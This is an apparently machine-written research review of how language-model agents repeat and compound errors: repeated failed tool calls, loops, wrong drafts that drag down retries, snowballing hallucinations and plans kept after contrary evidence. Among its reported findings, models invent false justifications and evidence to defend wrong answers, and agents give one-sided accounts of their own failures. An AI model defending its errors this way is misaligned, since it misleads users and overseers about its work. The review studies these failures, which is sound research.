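Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, in proportion to t^(k−1). Estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. At k = 0.6, the failure rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate one hour in. For humans, k was about 0.37, so the rate falls more steeply.

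The difference matters most on very long tasks. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, its predicted chance of success on a task ten times as long is 0.1% with a constant failure rate, 6% with a k of 0.6, and 20% with the human value of k. These figures are uncertain because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves differ most for very short and very long tasks.

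The declining rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from measuring what happens during a run. The average can decline simply because the hard tasks fail early.

The average risk among surviving runs can fall even if the risk rises within every run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the tasks start with a 1% risk of failure per step and half with a 10% risk, and that the risk in each run grows by 1% of its value at every step. After 50 steps, the risk in each surviving run is 64% higher than at the start. But the average risk among surviving runs has fallen from 5.5% to 1.7%, because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed. An analyst who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on.

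Liu and colleagues derive this kind of growth from a simple model of self-conditioning, in which the chance of error at a step rises in proportion to the expected number of earlier errors. If every step is equally difficult, the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without past errors and c is the strength of their influence. They did not estimate c from data. They also note that the error rate need not rise if steps vary in difficulty. For example, a coding agent may have to find the cause of a bug before making a routine repair. Its error rate could fall once it reaches the repair, even if its past errors still make new ones more likely.

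The comparison with humans has the same weakness. Ord observed in 2025 that human success declines more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. But Ord also pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would show this slower decline even if each person had a constant failure rate. The lower human value of k could therefore mean that people recover better from errors, or only that the people in the data differed more in ability.

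## Why a failed action is repeated word for word

Agents sometimes respond to an error by making exactly the same call again. These repeats are easier to study than most other errors that follow a failure, because a researcher can compute how likely a model is to write a given string before and after the failure enters its history. Most of the theory is older than language-model agents and comes from research on text generators that got stuck on one sentence, and on robots and game-playing programs that strayed from what they had learned.

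### Copying, inference and missing practice

According to the copying explanation, text in the input becomes more likely to appear again, whatever it means. A language model contains many attention heads, components that let it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) attributes this to two heads. One finds the earlier A and the token after it, and another, in a later layer, raises that token's probability. So if an agent has written "find_contacts" for a tool named "find_contact", an induction head will raise the probability of the "s" the next time the agent writes "find_contact".

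*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much small models rely on these heads by switching them off while the models predicted artificial sequences from patterns earlier in the input. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

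Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence makes a language model more likely to repeat it again. They gave a model of 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each word. More than 90% of the words were more likely the second time than the first, and further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. This happened even with meaningless strings of random words. In the model's training text, a sentence directly repeats the one before it only about 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply picked up the habit there. The effect was strongest for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability, as it usually does to its own output.

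Sinha and colleagues suggest that inference explains self-conditioning, because the model treats a history full of mistakes as evidence that more will follow. They compare this to how a model's personality can drift in a long conversation, except that here it drifts towards one that makes errors. Inference may use some of the same mechanisms as copying, since Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in general.

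The third possibility is that the model has had little practice continuing from a mistake, because it learned from correct text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this exposure bias. The recurrent networks they studied, then a standard design for generating text, learned to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use they had to continue from words they had generated themselves.

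An earlier remedy mixed some of the network's own words into the training input but kept the original text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that this could teach a network to repeat itself. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the network is trained to write "walk" twice. They instead used reinforcement learning, in which the network wrote its own continuation and received a score for it.

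*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) had already analysed the problem for programs that learn by imitating an expert. If such a program makes an error with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε errors over T steps, because one error can take it into situations the expert never demonstrated. In an example the paper cites, an error rate of 1% on correct inputs leads to about 29 expected errors in 100 steps instead of one. The output in this example stays wrong until another error cancels the first, like a wrong running total, so errors can multiply even if the program gets no worse at choosing its next step.

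Their remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), lets the program act, then asks the expert for the right action in each situation the program reached. The program trains on these answers and the earlier data, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the expected number of additional errors grows in proportion to T rather than T², as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited number of further errors.

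Exposure bias should be less of a problem for reasoning-trained models, because reinforcement learning trains them to continue from their own output, including their mistakes. But they only practice on the kinds of mistake that come up in training.

The three explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What a failed call makes more likely | What should reduce the effect |
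|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same call and others with similar wording | Taking the wording out of the history |
| Inference | Wrong calls in general | Evidence that the earlier call was correct |
| Missing practice | Poor choices in general, because the situation is unfamiliar | Training on situations that the model's own mistakes lead to |

Even when none of these explanations applies, an agent may repeat a failed call because it still has the same request and tools, and whatever led it to the call the first time may do so again. A test of these explanations therefore has to measure how likely the agent was to make the call before it failed.

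### Measuring the effect of a failed call

Gumaan made this comparison in *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and the like. Gumaan took a correct tool call and introduced one error, such as a misspelled tool name, a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. In a second environment, three of the models had to repair short Python programs, each with one deliberate fault, and Python itself produced the error messages.

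For each broken call, Gumaan computed its log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that string. The corrective gain G is the log-probability before the failure is in the history minus the log-probability afterwards:

G = log P(call | history before the failure) − log P(call | history with the call and its error message)

G is positive when the error message works as intended and makes the failed call less likely. But G was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4, which means that recording the failure made the same call more likely. In each model, G was negative for at least 90% of the individual calls.

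In the office environment, the average change was 1.03 per token. Gumaan describes this as a 2.8-fold increase in the odds of each token, since e^1.03 is about 2.8. (Strictly, it is a ratio of probabilities, but for unlikely tokens the two are almost the same.)

One of the broken calls was find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann'), which fails because the tool's name has no "s". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this call is ten tokens long. An increase of 2.8 times per token makes the whole call about 30,000 times (2.8^10) as likely. The increase can't be the same for every token, though. The person's name is in the request and the correct tool name is in the list of tools, so nine of the tokens may already have been almost certain. Nearly all of the increase then falls on the "s". If its probability was 1 in 100,000 before the failure, it is about 30% afterwards.

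Gumaan also expressed the result as shares of the combined probability of four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Because the correct call shares most of its wording with the failed one, its absolute probability also rose, but by much less.

Gumaan also checked what each model would write if it always chose the most likely token. No model would have produced the broken call before the failure, but afterwards they would have repeated it word for word in 19% of cases. That figure is an average, and the rate differs greatly between model families, as the results for the office environment show.

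| Model | Parameters | Corrective gain | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | −23.9 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | −18.6 | 41% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | −13.9 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | −13.9 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | −21.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | −12.4 | 0% |

Almost all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. The failed call also became much more likely in the other three models, but its initial probability was so low that some other call was nearly always more likely.

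### Separating the wording from the message

A failed call adds its own text and an error message to the history. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." The copying term is the change when the call and this neutral message are added to the original history. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral one. By definition, the two terms add up to −G.

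In the office environment, the copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small but positive, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this happens because an explanation of the error usually has to name the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative. Python's error messages made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this effect was far too weak to offset the copying.

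Further tests on two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, also point to copying. Neither a very short error message nor a longer one that named the right argument had a measurable effect on repetition. But a repeat became more likely when the message quoted the failed call, so that the call appeared twice. It also became more likely when the same call failed a second and third time, though the third failure added less than the second. This matches the levelling off that Xu and colleagues found.

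To test whether any failure would have the same effect, Gumaan put a different broken call in the history and measured the original one again. The effect fell by about 70%. If the models had only inferred that they were continuing an error-prone record, a different failure should have had nearly the same effect. The remaining 30% could come from inference or copying, because the two broken calls were variations on the same correct call and shared much of their wording.

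Repeats became more likely after every kind of message, when a competent agent would have moved on. This is stronger evidence that the models ignored the outcome than the small meaning term is. Gumaan also tried a message that the call had succeeded, and on average a repeat was almost as likely after success as after failure. But an agent that has successfully looked up a contact has no reason to look it up again either, so a model that understood both messages could avoid a repeat in both cases, and the difference between them would be close to zero.

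### What the small models cannot show

Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while the meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. SmolLM2 is the only family that Gumaan tested at several sizes. The pattern is less regular across families, where Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had a larger copying term than SmolLM2-360M.

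A line through all six models would reach zero corrective gain at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan calculated this figure to argue against relying on it, since leaving out one model at a time gives values from 20 to 79 billion. Even the largest of the six is far smaller than the models people normally use as agents.

The errors were also artificial. This let every model be tested on the same ones, and because no model would have chosen them beforehand, a repeat could not simply be the original mistake made again for the same reason. In real runs, the model chooses the actions that fail. When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks by itself, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an earlier failed action in the same run, compared with 3% for the constructed errors. The two figures count different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many repeats in real runs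 come from the model's original reasons for the mistake. One remedy Gumaan tried, deleting the failed call from the history, made exact repeats more common.

### Larger models and completed calls

The closest test on a larger model gave the opposite result. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeat a call and get back exactly the same result. They took 300 points in runs by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and gave it the history with or without its most recent completed call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the history included the call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when it didn't.

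The exact wording of the record hardly affected how often the model repeated a call. At another 150 points, where the agent had gone into a loop, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when the history contained the original record, 17.6% when it contained a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% when it contained no record. This suggests that copying is not the main cause, since the original record should then have produced the most repeats.

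Model size is only one possible reason for the difference from Gumaan's results. Most of the calls that Chen and colleagues studied were redundant rather than broken, so the record usually already contained the answer. The model was also inclined to make these calls. In a related test at looping points, Qwen3-8B chose the call 73.7% of the time when it had not yet made it. Copying can raise a probability that high only a little, but having the answer in the record can lower it a lot. Gumaan's broken calls started out very unlikely, so copying could raise their probability a lot, while the error message could barely lower it.

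In the same test, a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it left the figure almost unchanged, at 73.9%. When the note also gave the result, the figure fell to 29.0%. For this model, then, the large drop came from the result, with no visible effect from the presence of the call in the text. The benefit of a record wears off, though. The agent repeated the call only 4.9% of the time just after making it, but 16.5% of the time by the point where it had actually looped.

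These loops also occur in much larger models. Chen and colleagues found at least one loop in 29% of runs by Qwen3-8B with its full history, 26% by Qwen3-32B and 21% by Gemini 3.1 Pro. By contrast, *TIDE* (2026) reports that looping was negligible in DeepSeek and Gemini models across five environments, and that larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The two papers measure loops differently, and Chen and colleagues counted a run as looping if it repeated even one call.

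No experiment has yet applied Gumaan's measurement to failed calls in large models, but *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduced faults into tools and recorded what agents did next. In one of three set-ups, agents switched to a different tool after 68% of failures and tried the same tool again after 21%. One model with 120 billion parameters called the same failing tool twelve times in a row. Calling the same tool again is not necessarily an exact repeat, however, because the agent may have changed the arguments.

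An exact repeat can also be the right decision. In one *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) test, 15% of actions failed at random, so trying again made sense. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually retried nearly 60% of the actions that had timed out. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, never retried one immediately and often gave up on correct ideas. If copying dominated its behaviour, it should have retried at least some of the timed-out actions immediately.

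### Loops as a failure of learning

Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence that lack of practice contributes to the repetition. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of actions from its own runs. In each pair, the action to avoid was a repeated call, and the action to prefer was the model's first later action that broke the loop. Like DAgger, this gives the model practice in situations it gets itself into, but it doesn't require an expert. With older parts of the history summarised, the share of runs containing a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

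Despite the improvement, the model's success rate hardly changed, at 25.9% compared with 25.1%. The average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, and at points where the model had previously looped, it was now much more likely to submit a final answer. The improvement therefore does not mean that the model learned to recover. It also does not show that missing practice was the original problem, because training against repetition could also reduce loops caused by copying.

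In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models loop because of what they have failed to learn. They studied loops within a single written answer to a competition mathematics problem rather than repeated tool calls. When the models always chose the most likely token, the distilled model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the stronger "teacher" model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. In one case, the teacher was given the text just before the smaller model's final loop and went on to make progress, so that text was not enough to cause a loop in a model that had learned the task better.

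Pipis and colleagues use a simple model of learning to explain how this repetition can arise. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and repeat earlier text 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell the correct step from four others that look equally plausible, it divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Repeating earlier text, at 30%, is now the most likely option, although it was less common in the training examples. Once the model starts repeating, copying makes further repetition even more likely, but Pipis and colleagues call copying a catalyst rather than the original cause.

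An unchanged environment can have a similar effect on an agent. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave a language model a mechanical puzzle that required moving joints in the right order. After a failed move, the puzzle looked the same as before, so the model had little new information to suggest a different move. The model repeated sequences of moves more often in conditions with lower success rates.

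A model can also loop without repeating the same words. In another answer that Pipis and colleagues examined, the model made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started the problem again several times.

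## How a wrong attempt shapes the next one

When a model retries a problem with a failed attempt still in its context, the new attempt often goes wrong in a similar way, even if the wording is different. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Contextual Drag*. Unlike self-conditioning, contextual drag affects retries of the same problem rather than new work, and the failed attempt can come from a different model.

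### Defending an early answer

Researchers had already seen something similar within single answers. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. They nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before giving any reasoning. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

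After giving wrong answers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified them with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a false claim that it could have identified as false, because the claim fits an answer it has already given.

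"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses questions that tend to make a model commit to a wrong answer and then justify it. A model cannot test a large number for primality in the computation behind a single token, so its opening "yes" or "no" is little better than a guess, and its explanation then has to follow from that answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, error rates fell to zero on the senator questions, 10% or less on the prime-number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong first word.

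*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured snowballing from one factual claim to the next. In the largest model tested, a claim was 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The ratio fell to 1.71 when the analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which excluded topics the model knew nothing about. Differences in difficulty between topics could explain part of the remaining gap, as they could in agent runs.

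Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a wrong belief, but the model may still keep it. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that wrong beliefs tended to form in the first steps. The models' reasoning included doubts about the wrong belief in 89.4% of attempts, but they had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. They often invented evidence for it, especially when they had also worked out a correct alternative.

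### A wrong draft and an instruction to check it

In snowballing, the model has to continue an answer it has already begun. Cheng and colleagues instead had models start a new answer and gave them the wrong solution separately, as a draft to check.

The experiment covered 11 reasoning-trained models and eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two multiple-choice tests, a test of reasoning about computer code, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. In the baseline condition, the model received only the problem. In the others, it also received one or two wrong solutions, with instructions to go through each one step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and then write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model attempted each problem 16 times per condition. AIME and HMMT in the table are mathematics competitions.

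| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Code reasoning | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the usual drop in accuracy after a wrong draft as 10 to 20%, but the results vary widely. On AIME 2024, one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's correct attempts from 83 out of 160 to 28, while GPT-5's went from 142 to 141. On HMMT 2025, however, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8%.

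The size of the drops depends partly on which problems Cheng and colleagues kept. For each task, they took the three open-weight models with the best scores and kept only problems where those models' answers included at least two right and two wrong. This removed problems that the models almost always or almost never solved, leaving 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The three models solved the remaining problems only some of the time, so a wrong draft could lower accuracy a lot.

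Without a draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on all 30 problems and 51.9% on the selected ten. If wrong drafts had no effect on the other 20, its 34-point loss on the ten would average out to about 11 points over the whole competition. The selection is reasonable for studying retries, since people rarely ask a model to retry a problem it always solves, but the losses are not estimates of the average effect over all problems.

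The three leading models also supplied the wrong drafts, so the mistakes were those of fairly capable solvers. Because GPT-OSS-20B was never among the three, every wrong draft it received came from another model. Its losses therefore cannot come from repeating its own mistakes for the same reason it first made them.

The instruction to check the draft also contributes to these losses. When Cheng and colleagues kept the draft but removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, about ten points below its score with no draft. AIME 2025 showed the same pattern, so most of the model's loss on these two competitions came from the instruction to check. Checking makes responses longer, which Cheng and colleagues mention as a possible source of harm.

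Nvidia's Nemotron-32B scored about 67% on AIME 2024 with or without the instruction, and 83.8% with no draft. This drop is better evidence of contextual drag than GPT-OSS-20B's larger one. On the multiple-choice tests, GPT-OSS-20B also lost much of its accuracy even without the instruction.

### How close the new answer stays

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether models were following the draft's reasoning. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

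In an invented example, the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 8. A tempting start is (8 − 2) × 4, which makes 24 but leaves the 3 unused. A wrong draft adds the 3 and gets 27. A model that has seen this draft might subtract the 3 instead and get 21. A correct answer is (4 + 2 − 3) × 8.

```
      +                 −                 ×
     / \               / \               / \
    ×   3             ×   3             −   8
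   / \               / \               / \
  −   4             −   4             +   3
 / \               / \               / \
8   2             8   2             4   2

wrong draft: 27   new answer: 21    correct answer: 24
```

The new answer is at distance 1 from the draft because only the top operation differs. The correct answer is at distance 6 because every label except the 2 has to change. In this example, the model wrote a different expression but kept the idea that made the draft fail.

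Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers were significantly closer to a wrong draft when the models had seen it than when they had not. This difference remained when the prompt no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas. When models saw two drafts, their answers also stayed close to at least one of them.

The comparison has a weakness, because wrong answers to a puzzle may resemble each other even when solvers work independently, since they may fall for the same near miss. Models with a draft gave more wrong answers, and that alone could have made their answers more similar to the draft.

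*Try Again, Don't Look Back* found a similar result for computer programs, using a cruder measure: how closely the text of consecutive programs written by small coding models matched. Between 2% and 14% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program when the model started afresh, and between 33% and 68% when the failed program was in its input. Similarity rose by about the same amount in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The increase did less harm to the larger models, according to the paper, because their failed programs were better starting points.

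### When the model knows the draft is wrong

A bad draft can lower a model's score even when the model is told the draft is wrong. To test whether models build on bad drafts simply because they miss the error, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly told six open-weight models that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that they must not copy it. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B recovered to 76.9%, still seven points below its score without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the warning (25.0%) than with the draft alone (43.8%).

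The exception was MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where five of the six models did better with a labelled draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. But the label also rules out one of the four options. It does the same on GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, yet all six models still scored lower there than they did with no draft, with GPT-OSS-120B falling from 58.2% to 44.1%.

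Cheng and colleagues found mixed results when they looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these attempts, Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, nearly ten points above its result without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The Qwen3 models did better than they had without a draft on some tasks and worse on others.

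This selection favours the models. A model often discovers that a draft is wrong by solving the problem, so the attempts with a correct verdict probably include many of those that were going well anyway. This may explain part of Nemotron-32B's gain. It also makes GPT-OSS-20B's loss more convincing, since that model's accuracy was low even in the attempts where it had found the error.

On the Game of 24, a correct verdict on the draft brought GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy back to its normal level of about 79%. Yet the models' answers were generally still closer to the draft than answers written without one, so more wrong answers cannot fully explain the similarity. A model can still follow part of a draft's approach after rejecting the draft, even when it solves the puzzle.

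### Repeated refinement

Many systems have a model revise its own answer several times, on the assumption that each version will be better than the last. Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model wrote its first answer without a draft, then used each answer, right or wrong, as the draft for the next. Accuracy gradually declined over the rounds. Majority voting, which picks the most common of several independent answers, became steadily more accurate as the number of answers grew.

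Their AIME 2024 results suggest how refinement can do harm. GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.1% of problems when the draft was correct and 17.5% when it was wrong. If x is the share of correct answers in one round, the expected share in the next is

0.731x + 0.175(1 − x).

In this calculation, accuracy falls from 51.9% to 46.4% after one round and 43.3% after two, then levels off at about 39%. In the first round, the model changes 14% of all its answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The calculation is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard and uses figures for drafts by other models, but it shows that refinement can lower a model's accuracy even if a correct draft helps it greatly.

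Models may also repeat errors because they reason less after seeing earlier attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models wrote much less reasoning when the prompt included earlier solutions, and made few changes to those solutions. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although the feedback kept reporting a failure on the same test case.

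Agents that retry a whole task can still benefit from a record of their failure. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent made a second attempt to fix bugs in real Python programs. It finished without editing any source file in 30.9% of retries when it had no memory of the first attempt, and in 13.8% when it had the full transcript. Once it had edited a file that needed changing, it fixed the bug 44% of the time without the transcript and 46% with it. The transcript seems to have made the agent more likely to edit the code, but not much better at fixing it.

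Some of this benefit may have come from being told about the failure rather than from the transcript itself. The agent given the transcript was also told that the previous attempt had failed, whereas the agent without memory received only the original instructions. That notice alone could have made the first agent less willing to declare the job done without changing anything.

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found that agents retrying visual puzzles made nearly the same average progress with a written account of a failed attempt as with a cleared history. The agents wrote these accounts themselves, including the suspected causes of the failure and a strategy for the next attempt. In a set of 24 accounts, the agents always attributed the failure to poor execution or observation. Fifteen of the accounts included advice to resume the failed plan, and none included a different plan.

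### Narrowing without an error

*Pigeonholing* tested whether wrong answers also hurt performance when nobody asks the model to check them. A wrong answer appeared either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own reply in earlier turns, and the user then asked the question without saying whether that answer was right. The study reports average drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

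These are relative losses, and they don't show the large differences between models. When two earlier turns contained a wrong answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell from 45.6% to 16.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 84.6% to 79.3%. The coding figure comes from problems that each model had failed on its first try, so it applies to tasks near the limit of each model's ability.

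Three small open-weight models took six multiple-choice tests with the same mistake repeated in one to five earlier turns, and more copies lowered their accuracy further. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.1% with no mistake, 58.8% after one copy and 49.3% after five. The drop from one copy to five was more than 14% of its original accuracy, and the other two models lost more. Here, unlike in the running sum, a model could fail just by repeating an old answer to the same question.

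Correct examples narrowed a model's answers much as wrong ones did. *Pigeonholing* measured the spread of answers to 50 four-option science questions using entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. Llama-3.1-8B's entropy was 1.16 bits with nothing in the context, 0.34 after ten copies of the correct answer, and 0.48 after ten copies of a wrong one.

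A coding experiment is more informative than a multiple-choice test, where agreement on the correct option is not a fault. The researchers rewrote solutions to five programming problems to use a different approach. In one problem, the task was to determine whether a single swap could put three lettered cards in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally solved it by counting the letters that were out of place, but the rewritten program listed all six possible orders with the answer to each. When five earlier turns contained this program, the model used the listing approach in all 50 attempts, though it had never used it before. It wrote one distinct program across those attempts instead of 13.

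This result suggests that contextual drag does not depend on the attempt being wrong. Inferring its own incompetence from past mistakes might lead a model to make more of them, but it would not lead the model to adopt an unusual, correct method. The simpler explanation is that a model tends to produce answers similar to those in its context, whether they are right or wrong. This fits GPT-OSS-20B's results, in which a correct draft raised accuracy by about 21 points and a wrong one lowered it by 34. It would also explain why the model made less use of correct drafts after Cheng and colleagues trained it to start afresh following a wrong one.

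A model could still stay close to an earlier draft for several reasons. Copying may explain exact repeats, but it is a weaker explanation when the answer keeps the draft's structure and changes the wording. The model may also treat an existing solution as evidence of what a correct one looks like, which is sensible when most solutions are correct. And if a program already works, repeating it is reasonable unless the user has asked for a different one.

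Earlier answers can also widen a model's search, depending on the request. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a model generated possible paths in a simple test. When asked for one path per request, it produced only 11 different paths before new ones became rare. It found paths missing from that set when asked for five or ten distinct paths in one response, where it could see those it had already written.

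Building on earlier attempts can improve results even when it narrows the search. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared independent attempts at discovery tasks with attempts that built on earlier ones. Some form of building on earlier attempts generally scored higher than independent attempts, although the solutions were less varied and became more alike as the search went on.

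## Keeping a plan or belief after the evidence has turned

An agent is often right to keep its plan after a setback. Commands can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, and an agent that started over at every error would seldom finish anything. Persistence counts as plan anchoring only when the observations should have changed the plan, so the definition depends on a standard for when observations should change a plan.

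### When carrying on is reasonable

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) compared policies for reconsidering a plan, using simulated agents in a small grid world where targets appeared and disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, provided that replanning took little time.

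Many language-model agents work in environments that change slowly, such as files that mostly stay the same until somebody edits them. This favours keeping a plan without often reconsidering it. But these agents also plan around things they have not yet seen, such as where a server keeps its settings, so their plans can be wrong from the start. The agent then has to judge how strongly each result counts against its guess.

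Bayes' rule gives the right amount of revision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is 90% sure its plan is sound. A sound plan still produces a failure message 10% of the time, and an unsound one produces it 80% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the plan is sound is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 53%,

and after two failures it is

(0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 12%.

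The second figure is correct only if each failure is separate evidence. If the agent reruns a command that is bound to fail in the same way, it learns nothing, and its belief should stay at 53%.

Whether the agent should act on its revised belief depends on how many steps each option takes. Suppose the current plan needs five more steps, and the agent finds out only at the end whether it has worked. A replacement plan would take 12 steps and is certain to work. The agent could also use one step to find out for certain whether the current plan will work, for example by listing the files in a folder. The table gives the expected number of steps for each choice.

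| Chance that the plan is sound | Carry on | Check first | Switch at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2 | 6.7 | 12 |
| 53% | 10.6 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 12% | 15.5 | 12.1 | 12 |

Before any failure, the agent should carry on. After one failure it should check, although carrying on is still better than switching. After two, carrying on is clearly the worst choice. These rankings depend on how many steps each option takes. If a replacement took 50 steps, carrying on would be better than switching even at 12%, and checking would be better than both. In the web-server example at the start, the agent could have listed the files with almost no effort, but it created a new folder instead.

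The word "anchoring" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, so any influence from it was a mistake. An agent's early plan is usually relevant to its task, and keeping the plan becomes a mistake only when contrary evidence arrives, which never happened in the wheel experiment. The resemblance between the two effects is no reason to expect them to have the same cause.

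To give up a plan, an agent has to notice evidence against it, revise its belief about the task and then choose a different action. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same transcript, in which the agent continues with the plan.

### A belief that outlasts the observation

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried to find where agents fail in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In one example, an observation lists a knife on the countertop, but the agent writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. They call the cause belief inertia.

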